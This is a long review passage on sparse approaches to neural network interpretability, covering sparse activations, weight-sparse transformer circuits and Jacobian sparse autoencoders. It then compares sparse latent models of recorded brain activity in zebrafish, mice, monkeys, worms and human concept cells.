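Since most latents of ordinary language models don't match single neurons, some researchers train for sparsity from the start. They limit how many neurons are active, remove most of the weights between neurons, or make the computation from one set of latents to the next sparse. Removing weights has given the clearest paths from neuron to neuron, but only in small models that need a lot of compute. Limiting how many neurons are active doesn't guarantee that each neuron has a single meaning, and a sparse computation between latents can still involve any number of neurons.

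### Sparse activity

An early attempt changed the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, gave the MLP layers of transformers the function

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

SoLU multiplies each neuron's activation by its softmax share. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest numbers get by far the largest shares. Large activations in a layer therefore suppress smaller ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (2, 0, 2, 0). SoLU also shrinks a feature less when it is on one neuron than when it is spread over several. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its original length.

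In blinded tests, people quickly found a clear explanation for 60 percent of the neurons, compared with 35 percent in ordinary models, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. However, the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a normalisation layer (LayerNorm) after the activation function restored performance. LayerNorm rescales every vector to a standard size, so (0.1, 0, 0.1, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) give the same result, and a feature that SoLU has shrunk can return to full strength. Elhage and colleagues suspect that superposition survives in these small activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists this as the method's main limitation.

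Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, the most extreme form of sparse activity. This rules out superposition, because no two neurons can combine to represent a feature, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

The explanation uses a model with a single neuron, which is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is followed by a different word. If the neuron is active only for A, the model predicts the right word after A but has to guess among three words otherwise. If the neuron is active for A and B, the model always has to guess between two words.

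| The neuron is active for | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A only | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average negative log of the probability they give the correct word. This loss favours a neuron with two meanings over a neuron with one. Squared error, which SAEs minimise, favours neither, so Bricken and colleagues still expect sparse activity to help in SAEs.

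They concluded that changing the architecture can't produce language models in which every neuron has one meaning. The counterexample supports only the narrower claim that sharing a neuron between features lowers the loss when neurons are scarce. With four neurons instead of one, each feature could have its own neuron and the loss would fall to zero. Real text has far more than four features, but the example doesn't show how wide a network would have to be to give each feature its own neuron.

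Newer results are more encouraging. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose MLP layers use a TopK rule. The neurons in its main version, with K = 8, have an automatic interpretability score of 0.866. Moderate increases in width can make up for the performance lost to extreme sparsity. *TopK Language Models* (2025) also reports good performance with only a moderate increase in model size. These results are evidence against the pessimism of 2023, but they do not prove that each neuron has one meaning, since automatic scores were also high for some SAE latents of a GPT-2 with random weights.

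When sparse activity does work, the neuron itself plays the latent's role, so there is no need to trace a latent to neurons. *TopK Language Models* points out that this also avoids an ambiguity in SAEs. When an SAE has no latent for a concept, it is hard to tell whether the model doesn't represent the concept or the SAE missed it. But sparse activity leaves the weights dense, so it remains difficult to follow how one neuron affects another. The results also provide little evidence about ordinary networks, which don't have this constraint.

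### Sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed connections instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also applied a mild TopK rule to the activations, which left about a quarter of them non-zero.

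A neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept over the whole residual stream. Sparsity also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating a sparse matrix would normally fill in its zeros. The paper calls the coordinates in this basis channels.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and in another it has to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss. The circuit's nodes were single neurons, single channels of an attention head, and points where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. Its edges were the non-zero weights between those nodes.

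The search used learned binary masks and held excluded nodes at their average activity over the training data. At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark comes next.

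The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that one could have found this circuit by following the edges, without first choosing a task. That would be full neuron-to-neuron tracing. Nothing comparable is possible in a dense model, where every neuron connects to every residual channel.

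The bracket-counting circuit is harder to follow. The researchers described its six main channels, which have 283 edges, but left out another 59 channels and neurons, which have 1,217. Still, their explanation led to a successful prediction. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and so measures how deeply the list is nested. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model does make this mistake, as do dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the circuit's size, because the prediction concerned inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit.

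Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider with the same number of non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, but the researchers couldn't go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. Some nodes still serve several purposes, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

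**Explaining single weights.** Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how much of a weight-sparse transformer can be explained without choosing a task. They set one MLP weight to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model propose a rule describing those places. One weight, for instance, mattered mostly around verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted".

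They then tested the rule on new text. Keeping the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75 percent of the weight's effect, and keeping it only where the rule didn't apply had to recover at most 25 percent. Rules that applied to more than half of the text didn't count.

| Model | Weights | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Python model of Gao and colleagues | sparse | 15.0% |
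| Short-story model | sparse | 9.6% |
| Short-story model | dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | dense | 0.4% |

The two short-story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to have a simple rule. But even in the best model, 85 percent of the remaining weights had no simple rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

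### Do the small circuits show what the model does?

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on short stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and the advantage was weaker and less consistent on the third. However, the circuit search could produce misleading results.

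One task was to complete sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she", which circuits of about 10 nodes could do. Drori then changed the correct answers to nonsense, "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The model had never learned this task, so the search must have built the behaviour by choosing which nodes to remove.

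Pruning can also change a node's function. One attention head attends strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every word in the pruned model, where it still works only because the remaining nodes respond to names and almost nothing else. Another node is positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned one.

The most serious problem was that circuits could fail on new inputs. Sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" call for "him", because the pronoun refers to the first person. If the two people always have opposite genders, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second person. Drori ran the search 100 times on such sentences, and 77 runs found a circuit with a low enough loss. Many of these circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81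 percent of the time, so their rule can't be the one the model uses.

Normalisation is part of the cause. Removing nodes shrinks the activity, but the last normalisation layer scales it up again, so a few nodes can have the same effect as many. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger, but they didn't always generalise better.

Drori replaced removed activity with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced it with its average. Using averages gave larger circuits in Drori's models and may be more faithful. Drori also acknowledges that the criticism concerns the search rather than the sparse training. The prediction about long lists succeeded when Gao and colleagues tested it on the full model, so the criticism doesn't undermine that result. But the factor of 16 measures how small a circuit the search can find, and the model may use a larger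 one.

### From sparse models to ordinary ones

The simplest way to make a network sparse is to remove weights after training. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, did this with vision transformers, removing 70 or 90 percent of the weights and then retraining the rest. The circuits for recognising a class of image then contained about 3 or 9 times fewer weights, but slightly more nodes. A circuit used 15.0 percent of all nodes in the unpruned model, and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the pruned models.

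The circuits had fewer weights only because the whole network did. The same could be true of Gao and colleagues' factor of 16, since they also counted edges. Drori's replication partly addresses this concern, because it counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on most tasks. The more likely explanation for the difference is that Gao and colleagues trained with far fewer weights from early on, so the limit shaped how their models were organised. But Zhang studied images rather than text, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

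**Bridges** connect a new sparse model to an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained them to predict each model's activity from the other's at every layer. They also ran hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and trained the sparse model so that the hybrids' predictions matched the dense model's. A bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the activities of the sparse model's residual channels.

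In one test of the bridges, changing the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These are only two cases in four-layer models. A bridge translates one sparse channel into a direction across the dense model's residual stream, so it doesn't identify the dense model's neurons.

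**Factoring the weights** avoids training a new model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a trained weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

A layer of new units lies between A and B, and each unit reads from some of W's inputs and writes to some of its outputs. If W is the output matrix of an MLP layer, its inputs are the layer's neurons. Each unit is then a latent with connection sparsity in an ordinary network, which an SAE doesn't provide.

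The researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, then trained the non-zero values on more text. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a similarly sparse model trained from scratch, and needed 20.6 million tokens of text instead of 2.9 billion. They also factored single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Circuits of the new units needed fewer connections than circuits from other methods to reproduce the original model equally well. Two exact but dense factorisations of the same matrix needed more connections, so the advantage comes from the sparsity.

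Units in a sparse network can still have many connections, though. One experiment on the MLP output matrices of GPT-2 Small had 9,208 units in 12 layers, or about 767 per layer. With half as many non-zero values as the original matrix, each unit has about 1,500 connections on average, and with a quarter as many, it has about 770. Both figures are below the 3,840 connections of a fully connected unit, but still too high to trace a unit to a short list of neurons.

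Yan and colleagues also found that removing the sparsely trained model's circuits barely affected performance on two of four tasks. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found their circuits necessary. But Yan and colleagues trained their own version of the model without sparse activity, and they ranked nodes by attribution scores, which Gao and colleagues had found much worse than learned masks.

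Attention can also be made sparse after training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a method that does this without raising the original training loss. Sparse attention makes it easier to see which words influence each other, but not which neurons carry that influence.

### Sparse computation between latents

Sparse weights aren't the only way to obtain sparse circuits, as the blog post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* notes. The Jacobian SAE method leaves the network unchanged and searches for latents with few connections to each other. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train one TopK SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output. The layer then acts as a function from input latents to output latents, which decodes the input latents, runs the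 MLP, and encodes the result.

The loss penalises the absolute entries of this function's Jacobian J, the derivatives of the output latents with respect to the input latents:

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

With 32,000 latents on each side, J has about a billion entries for every token. But only k latents are active on each side, and the entries for all the others are zero. With k = 32, that leaves 1,024 entries, which a short formula gives directly:

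J = E_y W₂ Φ W₁ D_x

D_x holds the decoder weights of the active input latents, and E_y holds the encoder weights of the active output latents. W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's own weights, and Φ holds the slope of each neuron's activation function at its current activity. Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on the small model Pythia-70m took 72 minutes, and training a single ordinary SAE took 33, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two SAEs.

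In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries in J. At a moderate setting (λ = 0.5 for the largest model), the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those of ordinary SAEs, and the latents had similar automatic interpretability scores. Stronger penalties made the reconstructions clearly worse, almost entirely in the output-side SAE.

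The researchers repeated the training on networks with random weights, where the Jacobians were much less sparse and the penalty helped less. This control suggests that the sparse connections reflect something the network has learned and not just the SAEs' ability to satisfy the penalty.

A derivative describes only small changes, so a larger change in an input latent could have a large effect even where the Jacobian entry is near zero. Farnik and colleagues tested this by subtracting 1 from individual input latents, which typically had a value of 2.5. The Jacobian predicted the size of the change in the output latent almost exactly for 97.7 percent of pairs. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, 88 percent of the relationships were straight lines and another 10 percent were straight lines with a jump. Most of the failed predictions occurred when the input latent was close to such a jump. Because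 the test changed only one latent at a time, it would miss an output latent that responds only when two inputs change together.

**The neurons in between.** A sparse J makes it possible to trace latents to latents, but not latents to neurons. Each entry is a sum over all the MLP's neurons, and very different sums can give the same entry:

| How the input latent reaches the output latent | Entry of J |
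|---|---|
| Through 1 neuron: 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Through 100 neurons: 100 × (0.1 × 0.1) | 1 |
| Through 2 neurons that cancel: (1 × 1) + (1 × −1) | 0 |

The penalty is the same for the first two cases, although one involves a single neuron and the other a hundred. In the third case, the two latents have no connection in J, yet both neurons respond to the input latent and affect the output latent. The penalty also doesn't limit how many residual coordinates each latent uses, because rotating those coordinates leaves J unchanged.

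Unlike sparse activity or sparse weights, the method applies directly to networks trained in the usual way. So far it covers only one MLP layer at a time, and only the older type of MLP, which lacks the multiplication used in newer models such as Llama. Farnik and colleagues expect extending it to newer MLPs to be fairly easy. Connecting many layers would be harder, because J differs from one input to the next and the attention layers in between have no such Jacobian yet.

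## What have sparse models of recorded brain activity found?

Neuroscientists can't retrain a living brain to be sparse, so they build sparsity into the models they use to summarise their recordings. With these models, they have found groups of cells throughout the zebrafish brain, latents that track single stages of a monkey's arm movement, and latents from worm recordings that can be traced to a handful of named cells. How well a latent can be traced to cells depends on which part of the model is sparse and how specialised the cells already are.

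### Cell assemblies in zebrafish

An assembly is a group of neurons that tend to fire together. In *Neural assemblies uncovered by generative modeling explain whole-brain activity statistics* (2023), van der Plas, Tubiana and colleagues looked for assemblies across the whole brains of zebrafish larvae, which are small enough for a microscope to capture a large share of all neurons at once. The neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when they are active. The microscope scanned each brain about four times a second for roughly 25 minutes, and the researchers converted each neuron's brightness into a series of ones and zeros. They analysed eight fish, averaging about 40,700 neurons each.

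Their model is a restricted Boltzmann machine, the type that Tubiana and Monasson had fitted to handwritten digits. It gives an energy to every combination of neuron activities x and latent values z, and combinations with lower energy are more probable:

energy(x, z) = −Σ gᵢxᵢ + Σ Uₖ(zₖ) − Σ wᵢₖxᵢzₖ

Here gᵢ sets how active neuron i is overall, the function Uₖ sets which values latent k tends to take, and wᵢₖ is the weight between them. Two rules follow from this formula:

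input to latent k = Σ wᵢₖxᵢ

P(neuron i is active) = σ(gᵢ + Σ wᵢₖzₖ)

The first sum runs over neurons and the second over latents, and σ is the logistic function. If gᵢ is −3 and all latents are zero, neuron i is active 5 percent of the time. A latent with a value of 2 and a weight of 0.5 raises this to 12 percent.

The same weights appear in both rules, which should help with tracing. In the four-neuron example, an SAE's encoder could give neuron 2 a weight of −1 just to cancel a disturbance. In a Boltzmann machine, that weight would also make neuron 2 less active whenever the latent is active. Neuron 2 doesn't behave that way in the recording, so training would push the weight back up.

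Training raises the weight between a neuron and a latent when they are active together more often in the recording than in activity the model generates. A penalty of 0.02 times the sum of the absolute weights pulls every weight towards zero, so a weight stays nonzero only if removing it would make the recorded and generated rates of joint activity differ by more than 0.02. Unlike the usual SAE penalty, this one directly encourages sparse connections.

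In the fish that van der Plas and colleagues studied most closely, the average assembly contained roughly 500 of the about 52,500 recorded neurons, or about 1 percent. They counted a neuron as a member of an assembly if its weight was above 0.01 in magnitude. With 200 assemblies, each neuron belonged to about two on average, and at least 93 percent of neurons belonged to one or more.

The number of assemblies is a setting of the model rather than a discovery about the brain. The researchers tried many combinations of penalty and number of latents on this one fish, and 200 latents gave the best results on held-out data. They used 200 latents for most of the other fish and 100 for three fish with about half as many neurons. With 20 latents, the average assembly in the first fish would have contained 7 percent of the neurons, and with five latents, 27 percent. Assembly sizes changed little close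 to the chosen settings, but "500 neurons per assembly" still describes the brain at only one of several levels of detail.

Activity in the model was much less sparse than its connections. About a quarter of the latents were active at a typical moment, which fits the trade-off that Tubiana and Monasson found with digits.

**Do the assemblies match anatomy?** Van der Plas and colleagues found that the median assembly spanned an effective number of only three brain regions, out of 206 imaged, even though the model had no information about where the neurons were. (The formula is the same as for the effective number of neurons.) The median PCA component spanned 160, but PCA is easy to beat here because nothing in it favours sparse weights.

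A stricter comparison applied the same penalty to the decoder weights of variational autoencoders, which treat the latents as random variables. In the first two rows of the table, 0 means the model's error is no larger than the difference between the training and test data, and 1 means it equals the error for shuffled data.

| | Restricted Boltzmann machine | Sparse variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
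| Error in the neurons' average activity | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Error in how often pairs of neurons are active together | −0.09 | 1.23 |
| Latents without any member neurons | 1 of 200 | 122 of 200 |

The two models had similarly sparse weights, so sparsity alone doesn't produce useful assemblies. Van der Plas and colleagues attribute the autoencoder's less useful assemblies to its assumption that latents are independent and normally distributed. Assemblies in the fish often switch on together, so they aren't independent in these data.

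The Boltzmann machine also predicted single neurons slightly better than a regression that used all the other neurons directly. On a scale from 0 (a constant firing rate) to 1 (perfect prediction), the median neuron scored 0.24 with the Boltzmann machine and 0.20 with the regression. Both scores are low, so most of each neuron's moment-to-moment activity remains unexplained, and some of it is presumably noise.

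Some assemblies match known circuits. One pair covers the left and right halves of a hindbrain circuit that controls eye and tail movements. Each also includes a few cells from the opposite side with weights of the opposite sign, as one would expect from two halves that inhibit each other.

**From assemblies to connections.** The researchers used the weights to estimate how strongly two neurons influence each other in the model:

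Jᵢⱼ = Σ wᵢₖwⱼₖ × (average variance of latent k, given the neurons' activity)

Two neurons have a strong link if they share assemblies. Individual neurons have no counterparts in other fish, so the researchers averaged the links between brain regions. These averages had a correlation of 0.69 between fish. They also had a rank correlation of 0.39 with a map of anatomical connections, compared with 0.26 for ordinary correlations between neurons.

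This supports the model's description of regions much more than its lists of cells. The model has no direct connections between neurons, so if one cell directly excites another, a latent has to account for their shared activity. Van der Plas and colleagues leave open how closely their assemblies correspond to physiological ones. They also report that only 23 of 40 models with the chosen settings converged.

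One way to check the lists cell by cell is to examine the wiring of the same cells. *Hebb's Vision* does this in mouse visual cortex by imaging neurons' activity and then reconstructing the same cells with an electron microscope. Many of its assemblies overlap, as in the zebrafish, and some neurons belong to none. The assemblies responded more reliably to repeated film clips than random groups of the same size did, so they are not just artifacts of the method.

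### An autoencoder inside a model of mouse vision

Researchers have also applied SAEs to networks they had trained on brain recordings. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) started from POYO+, a transformer that predicts what a mouse is seeing or doing from the activity of its visual cortex. It was trained on hundreds of recording sessions with 256 mice. Near its output, the transformer represents each moment as 64 numbers. The researchers trained a TopK SAE with 192 latents on these numbers and inserted it before the final layer. The best version had 20 latents active at a time.

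The mice had watched striped patterns that drifted in one of eight directions at one of five flicker speeds. The original model identified both the direction (12.5 percent by chance) and the flicker speed (20 percent by chance) about 45 percent of the time. With the SAE, accuracy stayed above 40 percent.

Freeman and colleagues then measured how selective each latent was. The median latent responded strongly to 16 of the 40 combinations of direction and flicker speed, while the median for the transformer's original 64 numbers was 36. The SAE's latents are clearly more selective, but a typical one still responds to many combinations. Some of the difference is probably automatic, because only 20 of the 192 latents can be active at once, so each has to be off most of the time. The measure also used the model's predicted stimulus instead of the true one, so it shows what a latent does in the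 model more directly than what it reflects in the brain.

**Cell classes.** Some latents distinguished recordings of two classes of inhibitory cell, called SST and VIP after molecules they produce, although the transformer's training had never included these labels. In eight separately trained SAEs, latents for VIP cells also had more negative weights on the directions of the stripes than latents for SST cells did. This fits earlier evidence that many directions inhibit VIP cells.

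An "SST latent" helps identify the kind of recording the model is processing, but it doesn't separate cells within a recording. The experimenters used mice in which only one genetically defined group of cells glowed, so the label applied to the whole recording.

Setting the latents for one direction of motion to zero mainly harmed recognition of that direction. Removing the SST latents lowered the accuracy of recognising SST recordings from 0.73 to 0.56 but had no significant effect for VIP recordings. A drop for SST was likely, since the researchers had chosen latents on which a classifier for SST put positive weight. The lack of a significant effect for VIP is more informative, because it shows that the two sets of latents are at least partly separate. Some of the remaining latents carried information about both classes, so SST accuracy didn't fall further.

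These ablations show which latents the decoder uses, but not which neurons the latents come from, because POYO+ pools the neurons' activity before the SAE receives it. Its first attention layer condenses the whole recording into a small set of vectors, each a weighted average over many inputs.

If one of the 64 numbers is the average activity of 100 neurons, and a latent has a weight on that number only, the latent's effective number is 1 when measured on the SAE's inputs and 100 when measured on neurons. The latent's weights are the same for both measurements, so however sparse the connections in this SAE are, they would not show how many neurons the latent depends on.

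Attention adds a second difficulty because its averaging weights change with the input. The same latent might depend on 100 neurons at one moment and ten at the next, so it has no fixed list of neurons. A researcher could still score the neurons for one moment by applying integrated gradients to the whole path from the recording to the latent. These scores would have the same problems as other attributions through deep encoders, and each recording session would require a separate list.

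### Sparse models of the recordings themselves

An alternative is to fit the sparse model directly to the cells' activity. *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* (Pouget, Bhagat and Molas-Medina, 2025) describes NLDisco, a software package that trains sparse encoder-decoder models, including SAEs, on recordings of many neurons. The goal is to find latents that match something in the animal's behaviour or surroundings, according to Data on the Brain and Mind's tutorial, *NLDisco*.

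In a single-layer model of this kind, every latent has a weight on every recorded cell, so a researcher can read a latent's neurons directly from its weights without working back through a transformer. But an SAE's penalty still applies to activity, so the rotation argument holds and a latent's list of neurons can include every recorded cell. Pouget and colleagues tested their pipeline on artificial data and recovered the features that had generated them. This test is necessary, but it doesn't show that a latent writes to the right cells in a real recording.

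**DUNL** (deconvolutional unrolled neural learning) asks the reverse question, namely which components a single neuron mixes. Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals*, introduced it for cells that respond to several things at nearly the same time. It describes each neuron's firing rate as

rate(t) = g(a + Σₖ (hₖ ∗ zₖ)(t))

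Each kernel hₖ is a short pattern of activity that follows some kind of event. The code zₖ gives the strength of the response at the time of each event and is zero at all other times. The convolution ∗ places a copy of the kernel at each event, scales it by that strength, and adds up the copies. The constant a is the neuron's baseline, and g is a fixed nonlinear function.

Dopamine neurons are a good test case, because they respond to a reward first with a signal of its salience and then with a signal of its value. Suppose that the kernels are (0.8, 0.6, 0) for salience and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for value, that the baseline is zero, and that g changes nothing. A reward with a salience of 2 and a value of 3 gives the activity

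2 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) + 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 3.0, 2.4)

The middle number mixes the two signals, so averaging the activity over the first two moments would give 2.3, which depends on value as well as salience. If the kernels are known, the codes 2 and 3 fit the activity exactly. In the real data, DUNL's codes carried more information about reward size than averages over hand-chosen time windows.

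Sparsity here means few events in time. Without it, a single kernel with a different strength at every moment could fit almost any response. Training therefore penalises the absolute values of the codes as well as the mismatch between the predicted rates and the observed spikes. The network is called "unrolled" because each layer of its encoder carries out one step of the search for the best sparse code. This structure lets the weights be read directly as kernels.

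DUNL's components can be traced to cells by construction when the recordings are of single cells, as with thalamic neurons that respond to whisker movements. According to Ba, the team also applied DUNL to naturalistic experiments that recorded dopamine signals from axons in the striatum. Those components can be traced to a recording site, but not necessarily to a cell. DUNL also provides less information than an assembly model about which neurons act together.

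### One method in monkeys and worms

Sparse component analysis (SCA) looks for latents that are active at different times. Zimnik, An and colleagues, in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, minimise

‖W(X − ZV)‖² + λ₁ Σ|Z| + λ₂‖VVᵀ − I‖²

The table X has a row for each moment and a column for each neuron. The latents are Z = XU, where U holds the encoder weights. V holds the decoder weights, and W keeps moments of strong activity from dominating the error. The second term favours latents that are mostly silent, and the third favours decoder weights at right angles to each other.

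PCA can find the right plane for two latents and still choose the wrong axes within it, as Musacchio (2026) explains in *Sparse component analysis*. The second term in SCA's objective is meant to choose the right axes. Suppose that two latents each have the value 1 for one second and overlap for τ seconds. Their absolute values, summed over time, come to 2. If we rotate the latents by 45 degrees, each second with one or both of them active contributes √2, for a total of √2 × (2 − τ). This total is larger than 2, and the original axes are therefore sparser, when τ is below 0.586. SCA can therefore separate processes that overlap for up to about 58 percent of their duration. With more overlap, it instead uses one latent for what they share and another for how they differ.

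The rotation argument also applies to SCA, because none of the three terms depends on the neurons' own axes. An SCA latent can therefore involve few neurons or many, and each case appears in one of the paper's two kinds of animal.

In one experiment, monkeys prepared to reach for a target, reached for it and held their hand there. Most neurons in the motor cortex were active in more than one of these stages. SCA found eight latents. For each latent, over 60 percent of the variance across reach directions occurred in a single stage. PCA explained almost exactly as much of the activity, but its latents mixed the stages. SCA received no information about when the stages began or ended.

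Another experiment recorded 586 neurons while monkeys turned pedals with one arm or both. SCA found separate latents for the left and right arms, and both sets were active when both arms moved. But most of the neurons were active whichever arm moved, so the two sets of latents must map to largely the same neurons. In Northwestern University's *New Analytic Method Reveals 'Building Blocks' of Brain Activity*, co-author Joshua Glaser describes the method as separating computations that individual neurons mix together. Such latents are valuable because individual neurons are hard to interpret, but for the same reason, tracing the latents back to neurons would yield a long and uninformative list.

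In the nematode *C. elegans*, the same method, SCA, produced latents that were much easier to trace to individual neurons. Zimnik and colleagues applied it to recordings of 49 to 54 identified neurons in each of eight mating males. Mating consists of distinct steps, and many neurons in the worm's tail are active mainly during one or two of them. On average, SCA latents had a correlation of 0.47 with the behaviour they matched best, compared with 0.37 for PCA latents.

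One latent was active when the worm found its partner's vulva. It had large weights on the neurons PCB, PCC and HOB, which earlier studies had linked to that step. A latent for turning had a large weight on PVV, a neuron that drives turning. In the six worms that copulated, the latents for copulation tended to have large weights on SPC, SPD and HOA, which are also known to matter for copulation.

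These worm latents are probably the clearest cases of latents that can be traced to particular neurons. The objective was the same for worms and monkeys, so the sparsity penalty can't explain why the worm latents involve so few neurons. That reflects the worm's many specialised neurons, as expected from the rotation argument. Unlike monkey neurons, worm neurons have the same names in every animal, so researchers can compare a latent's weights between worms and with earlier experiments on the same cells. The weights were modestly more similar across worms with SCA than with PCA.

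The penalty on decoder weights protects against splitting, which also affects SAEs. When the researchers removed the penalty and used too many latents, SCA represented reaching outwards and reaching back with largely separate sets of latents, although the two movements use overlapping patterns of activity. Independent component analysis, a common method without such a penalty, had the same problem.

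### Concept cells

The most famous candidates for a match between one feature and one cell are the concept cells of the human medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus. A team led by Rodrigo Quian Quiroga reported them in 2005, in patients with electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy. One cell responded to various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to other pictures. Another responded to pictures of Halle Berry and to her written name.

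A cell that responds to a particular concept is easy to interpret, but it may not be the only cell that represents that concept. Experimenters regularly find such cells, which would be very unlikely if only one cell in a billion represented each concept. In that case, if they recorded 100 cells while showing pictures of 100 people, their chance of finding even one match would be about 1 in 100,000.

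Waydo and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in 2006 to estimate that a cell in the region responds to roughly half a percent of all stimuli. If the region has a billion cells, about five million of them respond to each concept. If a person knows 10,000 concepts, each cell responds to about 50 of them. A cell that seems to respond to one concept in a session with 100 pictures may therefore respond to dozens. The code is sparse by the Treves-Rolls index, but a full list of the cells for "Jennifer Aniston" would still have millions of entries.

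*Complete or Sparse* (2026) offers a theory of why cells with a clear meaning exist. It assumes that only a few latent variables are present at a time and that neurons' activity can't be negative. The paper proves that, with enough neurons, the statistically best code aligns individual neurons with individual latent variables. If there are too few neurons, the best code spreads each variable over many of them, but a sparse model can still recover the variables. The theory makes it less surprising that one cell can stand for one concept, though researchers still need to count how many other cells stand for the same concept.

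### What recordings leave out

Researchers can measure every unit in an artificial network without error and as often as they like. Brain recordings are more limited in several ways, and each limitation can change which cells a latent seems to involve.

**Unrecorded neurons.** Most recordings capture a small fraction of the cells in a region. Suppose an assembly has 500 cells among 50,000, about the average size for a zebrafish assembly. A recording of 100 random cells would include one member on average, with only about a 26 percent chance of including at least two, the minimum for detecting shared activity. A recording of 1,000 cells would include ten on average. The number of neurons per latent therefore depends on the size of the recording, and a short list from a small recording is weak evidence of how many cells the brain uses. The share of recorded cells that belong to each latent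 is safer to compare across recordings.

The choice of algorithm also affects the results. *Detecting neural assemblies in calcium imaging data* tested several algorithms on simulated recordings with known assemblies. Some did well throughout, but the results of two depended strongly on the number of neurons in the recording.

Unrecorded cells can also drive the recorded ones. If a hidden cell excites neurons 1 and 2, their activity is correlated, just as it would be if neuron 1 excited neuron 2. A latent fits both cases equally well, but in the first case it represents the hidden cell, which is missing from the latent's list of neurons. This problem also affects the scores that xCEBRA gave to grid cells.

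Timing could help distinguish the cases, but imaging is often too slow. In the zebrafish, the glow from one burst of activity faded over 1.6 to 3.55 seconds, depending on the protein, and the microscope took about a quarter of a second per scan. Spikes travel between neurons in milliseconds. Experimenters can distinguish the cases by stimulating or silencing cells, which is much harder than recording them.

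Electrodes shift and imaging planes move, so the next session usually includes different neurons. In another animal, all the cells are different, and except in very simple species, they can't be matched one to one with the first animal's. A latent's weight on a particular neuron then has no counterpart in the other recording. Even the worm recordings didn't all contain the same neurons, which is one reason SCA didn't find every type of latent in every worm.

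A latent's list of cells has to change with every animal, so researchers often compare something coarser, such as links between regions or prediction accuracy. *BrainWideBench* (2026), for example, tests how well models of recordings from several brain regions transfer from one animal to another. Success on such a test can show that a model has learned something general about brains, but not that a latent's list of cells is right.

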